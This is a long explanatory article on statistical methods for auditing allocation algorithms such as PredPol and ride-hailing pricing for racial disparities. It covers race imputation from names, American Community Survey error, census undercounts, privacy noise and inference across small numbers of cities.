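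Black residents lived on average 1,993 metres from a train station, 1.8 times as far as Asian residents, at 1,121 metres. White residents lived farthest from bike-share stations, at 601 metres compared with 324 for Black residents. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order of the scheme's expansion, which began in under-served communities on the South Side and had not yet reached some mostly White neighbourhoods in the northwest. For schools, hospitals and bus stops, the most distant group lived 1.2 to 1.3 times as far away as the closest group.

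The simulated people add no information about real ones. The program ignores a person's position within a block when it assigns race, so it would not show that a block's Black residents all lived at the end farthest from the station. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding traits such as income, drawn from figures for the same area. Unless those figures are broken down by race, simulated Black and White neighbours would have the same average income, whatever the real gap. The distances also don't show who uses a service. Nguyen and colleagues caution that groups may want different services, so unequal distances need not mean an unfair allocation.

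### Residents and users

The difference between an area's residents and its users is clearest in Farmers Branch, where the auditors counted PredPol's predictions for shopping-centre car parks as affecting nearby White residents. Officers in those car parks would meet shoppers and staff, who may come from anywhere.

Lettich and colleagues propose assigning each person to all the places where they regularly spend time, such as home, work and a supermarket. In their invented example, a loan model approves 40% of people whose weekly routine includes a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, and 60% of everyone else. An analysis by home address alone would not isolate that group. The method needs records of people's movements, which few auditors of city services have. The researchers tested it on synthetic data.

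Auditors can learn from ride-hailing prices without such records. Chicago requires companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish data on their trips. To protect riders' privacy, the city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and gives the start and end of each trip only as census tracts. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with the 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million. They averaged the fare per mile for each of 1,159 tracts and compared it with the tract's ACS figures.

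They split the tracts at one percentage of non-white residents after another, and for each split calculated a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average fare below the split − average fare above it) ÷ standard deviation of fares

A negative value means that fares were higher in tracts with more non-white residents. They then combined the values from all the splits into a weighted average, and did the same for other traits and for taxi fares:

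| Trait of tract | Ride-hailing, pick-up | Ride-hailing, drop-off | Taxi, pick-up | Taxi, drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | −0.22 | −0.32 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Residents below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Residents over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| High school education or less | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so the differences by race and poverty were small. Fares differed most by age and were higher in tracts with younger residents. Taxi fares did not differ significantly by race or poverty, which suggests that the differences in ride-hailing fares come from how ride-hailing works. However, the taxi data covered only 820 tracts and needed heavy cleaning because some recorded fares were implausible, including one of about $90,000 per mile.

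Pandey and Caliskan could not establish why fares were higher in tracts with more non-white residents. These tracts had fewer trips per square metre, so high demand was not the obvious reason. Trips ending there took longer per mile, which would raise fares. There may also have been fewer drivers, but the companies do not publish where their drivers are. Trip length may matter too. At Yellow Cab's rates of $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile, a one-mile ride costs $5.50 per mile and a ten-mile ride costs $2.58 per mile. If ride-hailing fares also include a fixed charge, tracts with many short trips would have higher fares per mile even if the algorithm priced every trip by the same rule.

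The records also contain nothing about the riders, as the researchers acknowledge. A trip to a mostly Black tract might carry a resident going home or a visiting nurse from elsewhere. The study therefore supports the claim that trips to tracts with more non-white residents cost more per mile, but not the claim that non-white riders paid more. To test whether they did, an auditor would need to know the race of at least a sample of riders.

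### Guessing race from names and addresses

Some records identify individuals, such as applicants for housing aid or owners of inspected buildings, but omit their race. Auditors can estimate it from surname and address. US law generally bars lenders from recording race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have relied on such estimates in cases against car lenders, including Ally Bank in 2013.

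The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with a certain surname living in a certain area, it calculates:

probability of a race = (share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race's population who live in that area) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and that 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans live in a given area. Multiplying each surname share by the matching area rate gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 2 ÷ 2.6, or 77%. A newer version of the method also uses first names. Both versions assume that, among people of the same race, names are unrelated to where they live, which fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

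Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the newer version on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who report their race when they register. The researchers labelled each voter with the most probable race, and 81% of the labels were right. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black. But the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

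Such errors mix the groups together. Suppose Black customers pay $10 more than everyone else. The group labelled Black is 74% Black, so it pays on average $7.40 more than customers who aren't Black. About 11% of the group labelled White is Black, so it pays $1.10 more. The measured gap is therefore $6.30, over a third smaller than the true gap of $10.

Real data can give the opposite result. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender, based on a driver with a standard record and car. Premiums in these data could therefore differ by race only through these three factors, so the test is similar to an audit of an allocation by neighbourhood. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters, in dollars a month. For the middle column, the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the voter's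 reported race to isolate the effect of mixing.

| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mixing alone would have cut the gap for Black voters by about a third, but using guessed race made it 29% too large. Because the method relies on location, it tends to label a Black voter in a mostly White ZIP code as White, and a White voter in a mostly Black ZIP code as Black. This makes the guessed groups more separated by place than the real ones, so their premiums also differ more. After adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

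This is a particular danger for allocation algorithms, because place determines the allocation and also influences the guess about a person's race. Xin and colleagues recommend treating the results as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to an alternative in which a trusted third party holds people's real demographic data and runs the comparison without revealing the data. Where a state's voter file records race, an auditor can at least test the same guessing method on local voters first to see how often it is wrong in each neighbourhood.

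## How accurate are the census figures?

Even if an auditor assigns every repair or patrol to the right block group, the audit's result depends on how accurately the Census Bureau estimates who lives there. For the ACS, the Bureau surveys only a small fraction of households.

### A few dozen households

The Census Bureau samples about 3.5 million addresses a year for the American Community Survey, according to Ricciardi's *Understanding American Community Survey Data* (2026). Households can answer online or on paper, and interviewers then contact some of those that have not replied. The Bureau's *American Community Survey Multiyear Accuracy of the Data* lists sampling rates for 2020 to 2024 that range from 15% of addresses a year in places with fewer than 200 occupied homes to about 0.5% in the largest tracts.

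In a city tract of ordinary size, the Bureau usually samples 2.47% of homes a year. In a block group with 1,200 residents in 480 homes, that is about 59 homes over five years. If half of those households reply unprompted and interviewers follow up 40% of the rest, the estimates are based on at most 41 responses. If a third of the households are Black, about 14 responses represent all the block group's Black residents.

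The Census Bureau publishes only five-year estimates for block groups because a single year would yield only about eight interviews in each. It publishes standard one-year estimates for large places and a simplified one-year set for areas with at least 20,000 people. A five-year average can differ a lot from the population on any one date. If a block group's Black share fell steadily from 50% in 2020 to 30% in 2024, the five-year estimate would be about 40%. An auditor who compared that estimate with patrols in December 2024 would overstate how many Black residents those patrols affected.

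The census counts everyone on a single date every ten years, but its figures become outdated. The Markup considered using the 2010 block counts for its PredPol audit and found that the Black, Latino or White population had since changed by 30% or more in most of the block groups in the audit.

### Reading a margin of error

The Bureau publishes a margin of error with every ACS estimate, at the 90% confidence level. Three formulas turn it into something an auditor can use. N is the estimated number of people in a group, D is the estimated total population, p is N ÷ D, and M is the margin of error of each:

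- standard error = margin of error ÷ 1.645
- coefficient of variation = standard error ÷ estimate
- margin of error of p = √(M_N² − p² × M_D²) ÷ D

If the number under the square root is negative, the auditor replaces the minus sign with a plus.

Suppose the block group above has an estimated 400 Black residents (margin of error 180) out of 1,200 residents (margin 250). The standard error of the Black population estimate is 109, and its coefficient of variation is 27%. The Black share is 33%, and its margin is √(180² − 0.333² × 250²) ÷ 1,200, or 13 percentage points, so the 90% interval runs from 20% to 47%. As a rough check, a simple random sample of 41 households, a third of them Black, would have a margin of about 12 points.

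With margins this wide, neighbouring block groups can be hard to tell apart. The test for a difference divides the gap between two estimates by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a result above 1.645 is significant at the 90% level. If the next block group is 15% Black with a margin of 11 points, the 18-point gap gives a result of 1.74, which is only just significant.

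Merging areas reduces the margin of error because independent errors partly cancel. Four block groups like this one would still be 33% Black when combined, but the margin would fall from 13 percentage points to about 7. However, merging hides any differences among the four.

The total population has a margin too. If the block group received 30 repairs, its rate is 25 per 1,000 residents, but given the margin on the estimate of 1,200 residents, the rate could be anywhere from 21 to 32. Ricciardi advises using the ACS for percentages, averages and rates, and taking population totals from the census or the Bureau's separate population estimates. An auditor can follow that advice by applying the ACS's Black share to one of those totals.

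### Where the errors are largest

Before 2010, small-area income figures came from a long census form sent to about one household in six. Spielman, Folch and Nagle (2014), in *Patterns and Causes of Uncertainty in the American Community Survey*, found that the survey's margins of error for tracts were on average 75% larger than those of the 2000 long form. They traced this to compromises the Census Bureau had made between cost, timeliness and geographic detail, and found that the quality of the estimates varied with who lived in a tract.

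Some estimates are nearly useless for a single tract. In *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization*, Spielman and Folch (2015) found that the margin of error for the number of children under five in poverty was larger than the estimate in over 72% of tracts. Block-group estimates come from fewer interviews and are usually less precise.

The errors also follow a geographic pattern. *Spatial Variation in the Quality of American Community Survey Estimates* (Folch, Arribas-Bel and colleagues, 2016) examined tract estimates of median household income for 2006 to 2010 and found more uncertainty in the South than in the North, in urban cores than in suburbs, and in poorer areas than in richer ones. These patterns persisted after adjustment for the number of responses, so sampling more households would not remove all of them. This is a problem for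 audits because the figures are least reliable in the poor urban neighbourhoods where concern about allocation algorithms is often greatest.

During the pandemic, the survey's response rate fell from 86% in 2019 to 71% in 2020, and the households that answered were better off than usual. The Bureau replaced its standard one-year estimates for 2020 with experimental ones. In the five-year figures, it reweights the 2020 answers using government records to reduce the bias, but it had fewer interviews that year, and margins of error grew in every five-year set that includes 2020. Because of limited resources, the Bureau has since also capped the number of households that interviewers follow up, which probably widens the margins most in areas where few people reply unprompted.

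### Who the census missed

Published margins of error cover only the chance involved in choosing a sample. If the Bureau systematically misses some people, an estimate can be wrong even when its margin is narrow.

The Bureau checked the 2020 Census with a follow-up survey, which put the net errors at:

| Group | Net error in 2020 count |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 3.3% too low |
| Hispanic residents | 5.0% too low |
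| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.6% too low |
| Non-Hispanic White residents | 1.6% too high |
| Asian residents | 2.6% too high |

These errors affect any rate per resident. Suppose a city sends equal numbers of patrols per person to an all-Black area and an all-White one. If the national errors held there, an auditor using census counts would divide the Black area's patrols by too few people and the White area's by too many, and get a Black-to-White ratio of 1.05 when the true ratio is 1.00. For a Hispanic area the ratio would be 1.07. A real audit cannot simply correct for the national errors, because those in a particular neighbourhood may be very different. Still, the national errors suggest that a city-wide ratio of 1.05 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

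The undercount can also affect the ACS. The Bureau adjusts the survey's results to match its population estimates by race, age and sex, and those estimates build on the census.

### Noise added for privacy

The Bureau must also keep individual answers confidential, and has long done so by altering the data slightly. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010 used "swapping", which exchanges the records of similar households in nearby areas. The Bureau then found that someone could re-identify over 52 million people in the 2010 data by linking it to commercial files. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of random noise to the counts, but it added none to state population totals.

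Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, found that the 2020 method produced data about as accurate as swapping had. The errors from both were generally no larger than other census errors, but could be substantial in places with few people. An error of five people changes the count of Black residents by about 1% in a block group with 400, but by half in a block with ten. Audits that work block by block, or that use block counts to divide up a police beat, should therefore combine blocks before drawing conclusions.

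For the 2020 to 2024 ACS estimates, the Bureau instead swapped some households and replaced some answers from easily identifiable people with modelled ones.

### What changed in 2026

Those estimates are the newest five-year figures, released on 29 January 2026 (Census Bureau, *Updates*, 2026). On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the 2021 to 2025 set in January 2027. That will be the first five-year set since 2015 to 2019 with no survey responses from 2020.

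In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned it from adding noise to its statistics, whether through differential privacy or swapping. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a guide by the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), the Bureau can now protect privacy only by coarsening figures, for example by rounding or merging them, or by withholding them. The department said its aim was accuracy, but APDU says the order doesn't guarantee more accurate data and puts neighbourhood and rural figures at risk.

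The first effect was a delay. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, protested that the Bureau had postponed the 2025 one-year estimates indefinitely because of the order. The estimates came out on 29 October, and a post by Census State Data Centers (2026) identified them as the first ACS release under the new policy. They cover only larger places, so they don't show what will happen to block-group data.

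Rounding would do auditors little harm. Rounding the 400 Black residents to the nearest 50 could add an error of at most 25, which is small beside a margin of 180. Withholding figures would be much worse. If the Bureau withheld every block-group count below 50, for example, an auditor who dropped those areas would lose the places with the fewest Black residents, which the comparison needs. Treating the gaps as zeros would understate the Black population there. Running the analysis twice, with zero and with 49 in each gap, and reporting both results would be safer.

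The race questions may change too. In early 2026 the Bureau proposed that the 2027 ACS adopt the government's new standard, which merges the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. *American Community Survey Program Updates* (Scanniello, 2026), a May presentation of planned changes, did not list the new question. If the Bureau adopts the standard, five-year sets will mix answers to the old and new questions for several years. The Census Bureau's *What's New with the ACS Program* set out a plan to convert between them, starting with the 2023 to 2027 set. The first set collected entirely under the new standard would cover 2027 to 2031. An auditor who compared a city before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new question for a change in who lives there.

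KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) describes a rule proposed in September that would prohibit the Census Bureau from collecting race and ethnicity in the census. If the rule takes effect, the 2020 figures would be the last full count by race, and the Bureau would need another basis for the population estimates by race that it uses to adjust the ACS.

### What error does to a measured disparity

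Random error in a demographic variable usually makes an association look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the variable:

- reliability = variance of the true shares ÷ (variance of the true shares + variance of the errors)
- measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose that in a segregated city the block groups' true Black shares have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the survey's errors have a standard deviation of 8, as in the worked case (13 ÷ 1.645). Reliability is 225 ÷ (225 + 64), or 0.78, so a true correlation of 0.40 between Black share and patrols would be measured as 0.35. In a less segregated city, where the true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability is 0.28 and the same true correlation would be measured as 0.21. An auditor could easily conclude that the software treats the second city's neighbourhoods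 more equally, even though the true correlations are equal.

Survey error shrinks rank correlations in much the same way, so the low medians in the PredPol audit are probably a little too low. Correcting for it would raise a median of 0.16 for Black residents to 0.18 with the first city's reliability and 0.30 with the second's, and neither is a strong relationship.

Census errors hardly shrink other measures. An exposure rate adds up a group's members across all areas, so overestimates in some places offset underestimates in others, as long as the errors are unrelated to the allocation. The same is true of the racial make-up of the most-targeted block groups, because the PredPol auditors chose those by predictions rather than census figures. If an auditor instead picks the block groups with the highest estimated Black share, some of those estimates will be too high, and any gap in patrols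 between these block groups and the rest will look smaller than it is.

Survey error can create an apparent disparity when the same population estimate is used to calculate both the Black share of residents and the number of patrols per resident. Suppose the survey puts a block group's population at 1,000 when it is really 1,200, but correctly estimates that 400 residents are Black. The estimated Black share is then 40% instead of 33%, and the estimated rate of patrols per resident is a fifth too high. Across many areas, such errors would make patrols appear more concentrated where the Black share is higher, even if they weren't.

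Error in a second variable can distort an audit more. Suppose patrols depend only on poverty, a rise of one standard deviation in poverty brings a one-unit rise in patrols, and Black share has a correlation of 0.6 with poverty. If the auditor measures poverty perfectly, a regression on both variables gives a coefficient of zero for Black share. If the poverty measure has a reliability of 0.7, the coefficient for poverty falls to 0.60 and the one for Black share rises to 0.24. The auditor would then report that Black areas get more patrols than equally poor White ones, although the gap comes entirely from error in measuring poverty. Since ACS income figures are least reliable in poor areas, an audit that adjusts for income should always check how much its result depends on this error.

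### Testing the PredPol auditors' check

The PredPol auditors ran their analysis three times, once with the published census estimates and once with each end of their margins of error, and reported the lowest counts. This is less cautious than it looks, because each extra run moves every block group in the same direction, while the main risk is that errors run in opposite directions in different block groups.

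In an invented city with ten block groups of 1,200 people each, one block group gets the most predictions. It has an estimated 240 Black residents (margin of error 130), and each of the other nine has an estimated 200 (margin of error 120). For simplicity, this example treats the total populations as exact.

| Figures used | Black residents, most-targeted block group | Black residents, each other block group | Black share, most-targeted | Black share, city |
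|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ends | 110 | 80 | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Published estimates | 240 | 200 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Upper ends | 370 | 320 | 30.8% | 27.1% |

Black residents are over-represented in all three runs, so the city passes the check. An alternative is to simulate the error by drawing a new figure for each block group from a normal distribution, with the published estimate as its mean and the margin of error divided by 1.645 as its standard deviation. The shares are then compared, and the process is repeated thousands of times. In this city, Black residents are over-represented in about 69% of the draws, and the disparity disappears or reverses in the rest.

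The lower-end run can even increase a disparity. It removes a larger proportion of Black residents from areas that have few of them, so the over-representation ratio in the example rises from 1.18 to 1.33. In Decatur, the published Black share around the median was 0.0%, perhaps because the lower ends there fell below zero.

The check can also be too strict. Suppose the most-targeted block group has 400 Black residents (margin of error 100) and each of the others has 300 (margin of error 210). The upper ends of the ranges are 500 and 510, so the city fails the check, yet Black residents are over-represented in 91% of the simulated draws.

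The auditors' count of at least 25 jurisdictions is therefore not a true minimum. A better method would draw new figures for all 38 jurisdictions at once, count the disparities, and report the range of counts over many repetitions. The results would probably change most in places like Decatur, where the most-targeted set is one block group. In Los Angeles the set has about 125 block groups, so random errors in its average are roughly a tenth as large as in a single block group. Survey error would also not easily erase a ratio as large as Portage's, which is seven.

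The published estimates already contain survey error, and each simulated draw adds more. The simulated correlations are therefore lower on average than the measured one, which is already too low. Simulation extrapolation uses this pattern to correct for the error. The auditor adds increasing amounts of error, plots how the correlation falls, and extends the curve backwards to estimate the correlation with no error.

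Drawing each block group separately also ignores the fact that errors in neighbouring areas and in overlapping groups can be related. The Bureau provides a way round this. For some ACS tables, down to block groups, it publishes 80 alternative versions of every estimate, each calculated with slightly different weights on the households. The auditor calculates the disparity with each version and then applies:

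variance = (4 ÷ 80) × Σ(disparity in each version − disparity in the published data)²

The square root of this is the standard error of the disparity itself, whichever measure the auditor has chosen.

### When the algorithm uses census estimates

Some allocation systems use census figures as inputs, so errors in the figures can misdirect funding. One of the largest American examples is Title I, which gives federal grants to school districts based on how many poor children they have. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated the errors in the Census Bureau's child poverty estimates and recalculated the grants each time. On average, the errors misallocated about $1.06 billion out of $11.7 billion. Adding noise under a strict form of differential privacy raised that by about $50 million, or 5%. Existing data errors therefore did far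 more harm than the privacy protection that critics were attacking, and they particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

These errors matter more when a grant has a cut-off. One type of Title I grant goes to districts where more than 15% of children are poor, or where more than 6,500 are. Suppose a small district has a true rate of 16% and its estimate has a standard error of 2 points. There is a 31% chance that the estimate will fall below 15% and the district will get no grant of this type. Steed and colleagues found that changes to the rules, such as averaging several years' estimates, could reduce both the misallocation and its unequal effects. With averaging, though, a district whose poverty rises suddenly waits longer for the money.

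CalEnviroScreen, California's pollution screening tool, also has a cut-off. It ranks census tracts on measures of pollution, health and poverty, several of them from the ACS, and the state uses the ranking to designate disadvantaged areas that get priority for funding from its climate programme. In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the tool from public data and estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (between 62% and 145%), worth $2.08 billion in total over four years. Small changes to the model, such as to how it standardises and combines the measures, could change the designation of 16.1% of tracts.

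Huynh and colleagues varied the tool's design, and survey error would add to the instability they found. An auditor can test both effects together by redrawing the ACS inputs using their margins of error, rerunning the ranking, and recording how often each tract crosses the cutoff. If mostly Hispanic tracts lose their designation in 20% of runs and mostly White tracts in 5%, the tool is less dependable for Hispanic residents, even if the published ranking gives both groups the same amount of money.

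## How much can a few dozen cities show?

Adding up more block groups reduces the effect of census error, but the 5.9 million predictions in the PredPol audit don't settle every other question in the same way. For a claim about cities in general, such as "this product targets Black neighbourhoods wherever police use it", the sample size is the number of cities, which was 38 in that audit.

Each city supplies one estimate of the disparity, such as an exposure ratio. Taking the logarithm of each ratio before averaging helps. Two cities with ratios of 2.0 and 0.5 have equal and opposite disparities, but the ratios average 1.25. Their logarithms average zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.0.

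The estimates differ from each other partly because cities really differ and partly because each estimate has its own sampling error. If τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true log ratios, s is the standard error of each city's estimate and G is the number of cities, then:

standard error of the average = √((τ² + s²) ÷ G)

Suppose τ is 0.3 and s is 0.2. With 38 cities, the standard error of the average is 0.058. Unlimited records from the same cities would reduce s to zero but lower the standard error only to 0.049. Adding 38 more cities with the same s would lower it to 0.041.

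Even 38 may overstate the number of independent cases. Ten of the PredPol jurisdictions are in California, including the adjoining cities of Clovis and Fresno. Three more are Birmingham, Alabama, its suburb Homewood and the surrounding Jefferson County. Neighbouring police forces deal with similar crime and may record it in similar ways, so their results probably resemble each other more than those of distant cities do.

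### Neighbouring addresses

The same problem arises inside a city, where next-door addresses often get the same treatment. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, give a formula for how much this matters. If each cluster has M observations and any two in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of an estimate exceeds the textbook variance by a factor of:

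1 + (M − 1)ρ

The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) is based on 1.1 million offers that reporters collected from the address lookup pages of four internet providers. A statistician warned them that they could not treat the offers as independent, because a provider may set one plan for a whole area, and nobody outside the company knows how large those areas are. So the reporters used a fixed threshold instead of relying on p-values. They counted a disparity wherever the share of addresses with slow offers differed by at least five percentage points between groups, such as the poorest and richest quarters of a city's addresses.

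Suppose a provider makes slow offers to 30% of 2,000 addresses in poor areas and 25% of 2,000 in rich ones, and decides on speeds in clusters of 100 addresses. The strength of the five-point gap as evidence depends on how closely the offers within a cluster agree:

| Correlation within a cluster | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent offers) | 1.4 points | 0.0004 |
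| 0.1 | 4.7 points | 0.28 |
| 1 (identical offers) | 14.1 points | 0.72 |

The reporters were right to distrust the p-value in the top row. They said that a rule based on p-values would have flagged more combinations of city and provider than theirs did, as we would expect from the formula. But their five-point rule doesn't solve the problem either. If offers within each cluster were identical and the provider ignored income, poor areas would still do worse by five points or more in about 36% of cities. The rule is much more reliable for the widest gaps in the audit, some of which are above 40 points.

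The audit also made income comparisons for 57 combinations of city and provider, but these came from 38 cities. EarthLink mostly rents its lines from AT&T, so where both serve a city, the auditors partly measured one network twice.

### Is 25 out of 38 more than luck?

The PredPol auditors found Black residents over-represented in the most-targeted block groups of at least 25 jurisdictions. If each jurisdiction were a fair coin toss, 25 or more heads would occur with probability 0.036. An auditor who would also have reported a surprisingly low count should double this to 0.073. The count of 21 for Latino residents is unremarkable because 21 or more heads would occur with probability 0.31.

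However, a coin toss is the wrong comparison. Suppose a city has 20 block groups of equal size, and Black residents make up 60% of three of them and 2% of the rest, or 10.7% of the city. If the software picked its most-targeted block group at random, it would choose one with an above-average Black share 3 times in 20. If everyone else in the city is White, White residents would be over-represented the other 17 times.

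A group that lives mostly in a few areas therefore has less than a 50% chance of being over-represented under a system that ignores race. The effect is strongest in small places, where the most-targeted set is a single block group. In Los Angeles, the set has about 125 block groups, and the group's average share in them would be above its citywide share about half the time.

The coin toss could easily understate the evidence about one group and overstate it about another. If the chance for Black residents were 40% in every jurisdiction, the probability of 25 or more would fall from 0.036 to 0.0012. White residents were over-represented in the least-targeted block groups of at least 28 jurisdictions, and the probability of that rises from 0.0025 with a fair coin to 0.057 if the chance is 60%.

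### Shuffling the map

A permutation test replaces the coin with each city's real geography:

1. Keep every block group's residents as they are.
2. Within each city, shuffle the prediction counts among the block groups at random.
3. Find the most-targeted block groups in the shuffled data, and count the cities where Black residents are over-represented in them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.

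*Investigating spatial scan statistics for multivariate functional data* (2021) uses this kind of shuffling, called random labelling, to test for clusters on a map. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a count at least as high as the real one) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

If 59 of the 9,999 shuffles reached 25 cities, p would be 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.006. Shuffling within each city matters because some departments received far more predictions than others.

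The basic shuffling test underestimates how often crime predictions and racial groups would overlap heavily by chance. Both are clustered on the map, but shuffling scatters the predictions. Two clustered maps can overlap heavily by chance far more often than a clustered map and a scattered one.

Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2021), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, show the effect on a small map of tiles, half high-income and half low-income. A service picks six tiles, and the auditor reports bias if one type's selection rate is more than 1.2 times the other's. If the service picks tiles at random, the auditor reports bias 60.84% of the time, because any split other than three and three gives a ratio of at least 2. If it has to pick a two-by-three block, the auditor always reports bias, because every such block on the map contains four tiles of one type and two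 of the other.

An auditor can allow for clustering by shuffling adjoining block groups as a unit. Majumdar and colleagues instead remove the broad geographic patterns from both maps and compare what is left. They simulated unrelated but clustered maps of 2,080 Chicago block groups. Ordinary tests found a false association more than 5% of the time, and filtering brought the rate below 5%. However, filtering may remove some of a real disparity if it follows the same broad pattern as segregation.

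Having more residents in each city doesn't remove accidental overlap. In simulations of fair cities by Jafta and colleagues, raising the number of residents from 400 to 1,600 halved the random variation within a city, from 0.0046 to 0.0023 on their disparity scale. The variation between cities fell only from 0.0050 to 0.0046, because it came from how two smooth maps happened to line up. A test that ignored harmless clustering therefore got worse with more data, wrongly flagging 11.0% of the fair cities with 400 residents and 21.4% of those with 1,600.

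### Why noise makes cities look more unequal

Survey error in the racial make-up of block groups tends to weaken a measured correlation, whereas sampling error in the final estimates exaggerates how much cities differ from each other. If 38 cities were all perfectly fair and each log ratio had a standard error of 0.5, the most extreme city would typically show a ratio of about 2.9.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem in comparisons of a model's accuracy across many groups. Their central result also applies to cities:

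variance of the estimates = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction is to subtract the last term and report zero if the result is negative. Suppose the log ratios of 38 cities have a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average squared standard error is 0.16, the true variance is 0.09 and the true standard deviation is only 0.3.

Lum and colleagues found that all the common summaries of disparity they tested, including the gap between the best and worst groups, are too high on average. In one of their simulations, a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people, but the measured accuracy of the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 28 points.

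Confidence intervals for the result also need correcting for noise. Analysts usually compute them with the bootstrap, drawing new samples from the data with replacement and recording how the result varies. Each new sample contains the noise in the original data, and resampling adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. In simulations with equal group sizes and real differences between the groups, 95% intervals contained the true value 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% when the variance was subtracted once and 94.9% when it was subtracted twice.

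The correction changed their conclusion on real data too. They trained a model to predict which people in a 1994 census dataset earned over $50,000. The model's ability to identify high earners clearly seemed to vary by race and by age before the correction, but the corrected intervals for these differences included zero.

### Partial pooling

Once an auditor has an estimate of the true spread, it can improve the figure for each city. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) sets out the options for disparities that may vary between areas. Complete pooling gives every area the same disparity, which hides real differences. No pooling estimates each area from its own data alone, which is unreliable where data are scarce. Partial pooling is a compromise, and in its simplest form it pulls each city's estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on its precision:

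weight = between-city variance ÷ (between-city variance + the city's sampling variance)

pooled estimate = average + weight × (city's estimate − average)

Suppose the average log ratio is 0.3 and the between-city standard deviation is 0.3. Two cities both have a measured log ratio of 1.0, or a ratio of 2.72:

| City | Standard error | Weight | Pooled log ratio | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
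| Small | 0.5 | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26 | 0.49 | 1.62 |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.53 |

The same measurement is weak evidence of an unusual disparity in the small city and strong evidence in the large one. Pooling also narrows the small city's 95% interval for the ratio, from between 1.02 and about 7.2 to between 0.98 and about 2.7.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), a study of racial bias in police searches, uses a more elaborate version to estimate search standards even for departments with few stops.

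Pooling assumes the auditor has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect a larger disparity in one city than in another. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018), which applies the method to towns' crime rates, suggests separate starting assumptions for different regions if some are more prone to crime. In an audit, that would mean pulling a southern city's estimate towards the southern average if disparities are generally larger in the south.

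The method can also hide a real outlier. Portage's most-targeted areas had a Black share at least seven times the city's. If the log of that ratio had a standard error of 0.5, the same average and spread would pull the ratio down to about 2.1. That is the best guess if Portage is an ordinary member of the set, but it seriously understates the disparity if Portage is an outlier. The auditor should publish the raw and pooled figures side by side and investigate what happened in cities like Portage.

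### When one regression covers every city

Some questions, such as whether predictions rise with the Black share among areas of equal income, require a single regression on all the block groups. Standard software can allow for clustering by city, but its formulas assume many clusters that don't differ too much. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the rule of thumb that 42 or 50 clusters are enough, since 20 can work in favourable cases and 200 can fail in unfavourable ones. When half of all observations were in one cluster, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters.

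The PredPol data have a milder version of this problem. The auditors counted 135 stable block groups, 2% of the total, which implies that Los Angeles alone had between a quarter and a half of all the block groups. A single regression would therefore largely describe Los Angeles. One check is to rerun it 38 times, leaving out a different city each time, and see whether the result changes.

The simplest alternative is to estimate the disparity separately in each city and test the average of the 38 results:

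t = √G × average of the city estimates ÷ their standard deviation

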